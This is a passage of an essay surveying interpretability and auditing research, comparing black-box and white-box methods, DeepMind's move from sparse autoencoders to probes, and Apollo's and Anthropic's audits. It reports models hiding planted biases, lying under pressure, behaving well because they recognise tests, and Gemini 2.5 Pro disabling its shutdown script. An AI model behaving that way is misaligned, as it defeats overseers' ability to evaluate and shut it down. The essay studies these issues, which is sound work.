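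Much of that variation seems to depend on how openly a model reveals its bias. The auditor did better without white-box tools when the model's written reasoning more often mentioned using the patient's race, age or sex (the correlation was 0.79). In Pando, too, asking worked best on models that gave truthful explanations. In AuditBench, white-box tools did slightly worse on average than no extra tool when models were trained more strongly against confessing. Black-box tools with a helper model lost most of their gains on models trained on conversations, but text completion still worked very well on those trained on documents. A company that tests its tools on models that openly reveal their behavior will probably overestimate how well black-box methods work on models that conceal it.

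The results also depend on the auditor. People can drop a tool that isn't working and pursue a hunch, while the agent in AuditBench often did neither. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve. A better agent would have noticed the feature for programming contests, so some white-box tools may be more useful than their AuditBench scores suggest. A better agent probably wouldn't have improved the sparse autoencoder's results in Pando, because Zhong and colleagues checked the autoencoder's scores directly, without an agent, and found that they separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones no better than chance.

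### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The way a flaw is planted in a model can make either kind of tool look more effective than it is. The traces in the first word-game models did this for white-box tools, and training on documents does it for text completion, a black-box method.

Researchers are trying to make their models more natural, but their remedies can conflict. Cywiński and colleagues mixed ordinary chat into the training data to remove misleading traces from the activations. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against this, because in their medical models it changed the style of the written reasoning, for example by adding bullet points. Their models had hardly any traces in the activations to begin with, so both groups may be right about their own models. They recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

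new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

In the model examined most closely, the bias was about as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, while the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style were closer to the original model's. But a model can pass all of these checks and still have acquired its flaw in one short burst, so doubt remains about goals that develop gradually.

Researchers can instead test on flaws that nobody planted for the experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues did some of this with well-known open-weight models that lie about politically sensitive subjects under pressure, and their probes detected those lies. To label a statement as a lie, they needed evidence that the model believed otherwise. One black-box way to get this evidence is to remove the pressure, ask again and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can score a white-box tool only on flaws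 they already know about, and most known natural flaws were caught through behaviour. If a tool found a flaw with no trace in behaviour, researchers would struggle to distinguish it from a false alarm.

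## How laboratories, institutes and funders have moved between the two

Research organisations have had to choose their methods while experimental results still conflict. Papers, author lists and job advertisements show what they chose. Their reasons are harder to know, because many organisations give none and others may leave some out.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to Wiblin, the autoencoders for a single family of models, Gemma 2, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as GPT-3. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving this work lower priority.

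Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so nobody can check an autoencoder's features against one. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, they should make something possible now. So the team compared autoencoders with simpler tools on a practical task.

The task was to recognise when a user means harm. The researchers took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and put others inside instructions that made them innocent, such as a request to count the words. They trained probes on about 4,000 of these prompts, using the activations of a small open-weight model, Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

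An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector. The researchers compared it with sparse probes, which use only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less able to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe did better, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

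To test whether the autoencoder was losing information, the team trained a linear probe on its reconstruction, the vector made by adding the features back together. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the chat-trained autoencoder. A probe that scores 0.999 ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in one pair in a thousand, while one that scores 0.95 does so in one pair in twenty.

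The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to clean the data. One feature separated the two collections well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find similar faults in datasets without using autoencoders, as they report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

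Smith and colleagues say their own result wouldn't have been enough to make them change course. They were also influenced by poor results elsewhere, including on unlearning and steering. Not all of those results were independent of DeepMind's, since two of its researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, later found poor results too, using artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance.

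The experiment is a good reason not to use autoencoders to detect something you can already label, but a weaker reason to stop using them to find things nobody has thought to look for. Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring mysterious behaviour, though they said they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the other methods in this experiment.

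The team had replaced a complex white-box method with a simpler one, a linear probe. This was still white-box research, because linear probes also read a model's activations.

### The pragmatic programme

The larger change came at the end of 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that their team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and judge its methods by whether they helped.

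Each project needs what the team calls a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. For example, a project that eventually aims to find hidden goals in powerful systems might use an auditing game with a planted goal. The team starts with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and designs something new only when those fail. It gives exploratory work about two weeks to show promise.

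One interpretability team investigated a case of apparent self-preservation without examining the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting shutdown came first. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

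The rewritten prompt is decent evidence that the model was confused, because the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour changed as predicted. It is less conclusive about the model's motive, since a model could also obey a clear order for reasons it didn't have when the order was vague. But the team no longer believes white-box evidence is inherently more rigorous. Either kind can mislead, and the team thinks rigour comes from researchers trying to prove themselves wrong.

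*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons for the change. Models now behave in ways worth investigating, and researchers can plant realistic flaws in them. Existing interpretability techniques work poorly on long chains of thought and on agents that use tools. The Google team was also disappointed with progress on full reverse-engineering, including its own.

Google now uses probes to look for users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind them. The main difficulty was very long prompts, where one harmful sentence hardly changes a probe's score if that score is an average over every token. The researchers instead took the highest token score from each of several small scoring functions and added those scores together.

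They also combined the probe, a white-box method, with a language model that reads the prompt, a black-box method. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. In tests, the combination worked better than either method alone. It made fewer errors than the language model at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. It did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

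### The case for understanding everything

Some researchers think DeepMind's team gave up too soon. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the attempt to understand neural networks fully. (Gao was giving a personal opinion, not OpenAI's.)

Gao compares behavioural testing to fixing a program by adding lines that print out what it is doing. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture is often misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run, may reveal at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

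The post also argues, against critics, that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. They can test whether a small circuit, a set of connected parts, produces some behaviour by replacing everything outside the circuit with average values and checking whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. Gao's group has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

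That reduction is impressive, but the group achieved it by training new models to have simple circuits rather than finding them in an existing model. Gao only guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. According to the post, every current method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

In the comments, one reader argued that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a single reliable answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The reader asked why, if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more robust, that shouldn't be called pragmatic. Another reader thought full understanding might eventually achieve more, because training against a simple internal warning sign encourages the model to hide it, while developers who understand the fault might correct it at the source.

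DeepMind's critics also object to how its team chooses projects. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict what a theory would be good for before inventing it. Another replies that most progress comes from modest steps. I doubt either side can win this argument with historical examples, because people mostly remember the curiosity-driven research that succeeded.

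Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the interpretability company, made the newest case for full understanding in October 2026, when he argued that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his best example, a neuron in an old image classifier that responds to both cats and cars. For years people took this as proof of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that the neuron responds to V shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share.

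He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron) have one main job. A 2023 project of his at OpenAI had judged only about 2% of neurons readable, but thezvi warns that the two figures don't measure the same thing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. The worry is reasonable, because people can find a theme in almost any set of examples if they look hard enough. A good test would be whether people can predict, from the proposed meaning alone, which new examples will activate the neuron.

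### Apollo Research and Anthropic

Apollo Research has clearly changed direction, but the reasons are less clear. In April 2024, when it announced the paper by Casper and colleagues, which some of its staff had helped write, it called interpretability-based evaluation "a core part of Apollo's vision". It wanted to establish both how a model behaves and why. Six of its researchers, including Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey of the field's unsolved problems.

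Apollo now groups its recent research under the heading "Science of Scheming". In its 2026 papers, it asks whether models are becoming better behaved or just better at doing what they think their graders reward, and argues that outsiders should assess training runs. Its task as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI doesn't explicitly include analysing models' internals. Apollo still aims to learn why models misbehave, not just to count right and wrong answers, but interpretability is no longer as central to its work as it was in 2024. By January 2026, Chughtai was publishing as a member of Google DeepMind.

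Lack of access may be one reason for Apollo's change, because an institute that wants to evaluate the leading closed models has had little chance to use interpretability tools on them. Apollo may also have lost researchers, or found that developers wanted behavioural tests more. These explanations are guesses. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement remarked that most people change direction without publicising it.

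Anthropic moved the other way, at least in how it audits models before release. Its *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes foundational research, mainly on how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. By 2025, its interpretability researchers were helping to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it from the activations, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it.

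The audit is one of the clearest cases of white-box work changing the result of a safety test before a release. It also required judgement, because several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, and the researchers had to work out which ones really suppressed its awareness of being tested. If they had searched only for the direction that produced the most blackmail, they might have created the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it.

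Lindsey's team began by asking what would happen if the model thought it was in ordinary use, rather than with a proxy task. Anthropic also continues to trace circuits in large models, which Gao counts as ambitious interpretability. The company added white-box tools to a mostly behavioural process while its interpretability researchers took on more practical work. DeepMind's interpretability researchers took up black-box methods, so the two teams now look broadly more alike.

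### Counting people and money

The available figures are rough and cover different things. In July 2025, Nanda estimated that "a couple of hundred people" worked on mechanistic interpretability. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. Its list of names for that agenda includes Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the boundary is evidently loose. The comparison with black-box research depends more on whether the 500 or more people in iterative alignment count as safety researchers than on anything DeepMind or Apollo did.

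Shifts in funding are even harder to trace. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions in passing that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after an early success in 2023. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, but a company's valuation is weak evidence of how much is spent on safety research. Neither figure has a counterpart for black-box research, and a call for proposals would show only what a funder hoped to support, not what it paid for.

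Nanda thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other safety research. The idea of understanding an alien mind appeals to people, they can start with little computing power, and good tutorials are available, including those from the training course ARENA. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, can take someone from no background to a conference paper in a few months. Hindustan Times' *How Neel Nanda came to lead a Google DeepMind team* reported in September 2025 that Nanda had mentored more than 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. In a field of a few hundred people, one mentor can evidently make a difference. This evidence doesn't show how many training places each side has, and many trainees use both kinds of method.

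Enthusiasm for one approach need not reduce enthusiasm for the other. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance work. The interviewer chose them partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and warns against treating them as representative. The interviews also predate most of the disappointing results for autoencoders, so they are useful mainly as a record of opinion at the time.

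### How far apart the two camps are

Reis and La Cava make the strongest claim that the division keeps researchers apart. They say most work uses only one approach, behavioural or representational, which leaves models vulnerable to faults the other might catch.

The evidence for a gap specifically between black-box and white-box research is thin and consists mostly of remarks in papers. One paper criticises researchers for studying explanations based on inputs separately from explanations based on internals. Another says that mechanistic interpretability has its own terminology, which makes collaboration harder. A third describes isolated groups with conflicting terms, but all of those groups study behaviour. If behavioural researchers also ignore one another, the field may just be fragmented in general.

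*Towards Integrated Alignment* gives only one count, the number of publications per year that match "Artificial Intelligence alignment" in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. That number has grown quickly, but it would have grown whether or not black-box and white-box researchers communicated with each other, and PubMed is an odd source for their work.

Citations would be a better test of whether the two camps read each other. The Shallow Review lists 424 papers under its black-box and white-box headings, of which 202 are white-box. If authors ignored the division, about 48% of the citations from black-box papers to others on this list would go to white-box papers. A share of 40% would suggest that the camps read each other, and 5% that they hardly do. Researchers would also have to allow for subject, since a paper on lie detection naturally cites other papers on lie detection.

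Individual careers suggest that researchers often move between black-box and white-box work. Iván Arcuschin led the mainly behavioural study in which models gave the same answer to a question and its reverse. He also worked with DeepMind's team on what models learn from reasoning training. In that project, a base model, trained to predict text but without the reasoning training, wrote the text. A reasoning model was used to determine when to change the base model's activations so that it would go back and reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The skills also overlap. Nanda and colleagues point out that choosing a precise edit to a prompt is much like choosing a precise change to a model's activations, because both require the researcher to rule out other explanations.

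Publication venues don't seem to separate the two camps much either, since both kinds of work appear at the big machine learning conferences and on the Alignment Forum. Access to models is a stronger barrier, as Reis and La Cava also mention. An outside researcher willing to use both methods may still have to use them on different models.

Whatever the size of the gap, they want developers to combine the two approaches in what they call Integrated Alignment, which borrows ideas from immunology and computer security. The most useful idea is strategic diversity, which means checking a model with methods unlike the ones used to train it. If a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its replies and then tests it with more ratings, both steps may reward flattery. A check on the model's activations might fail in different cases. Kramár and colleagues' combination of a probe and a language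 model is a small working example of combining methods, but doing so helps only if the methods' errors differ, which somebody has to measure.

### Whether the labels matter

DeepMind's team doesn't much care whether its work still counts as mechanistic interpretability, which is some evidence that labels merely follow what researchers do. The change in how the team measured success seems to have affected its work much more than the label did. In 2024 it judged autoencoders by how closely they could reconstruct activations with few features, and kept building better ones. Once it judged them by how useful they were on practical tasks, it moved on from them to other work.

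*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that such standards decide which research survives. White-box researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but reviewers compare their results with those of black-box methods, which don't require that work. Research that beats the black-box method continues, whether or not it has taught anyone much about the model. The critique describes the risk fairly, but researchers also learned from comparisons with simple methods that some exciting results were less impressive than they seemed.

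A label could have a similar effect if a funder set aside money for "white-box" research or recruited reviewers from only one camp. Applicants would then have a reason to add a probe to a project that didn't need one. But growth in white-box papers after such a change wouldn't prove that the label caused it, because funders and reviewers often rename their categories to match what researchers are already doing.

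An experiment could separate the two explanations. A funder could send reviewers proposals with identical methods, budgets and expected results, described as interpretability to half of the reviewers and as monitoring or evaluation to the other half. If the scores differed, the label would be affecting what gets funded. The funder could also test whether the label affects what people study. It could change the wording of its calls between rounds, keep the money and reviewers the same, and see whether applicants propose different experiments or only describe them differently.
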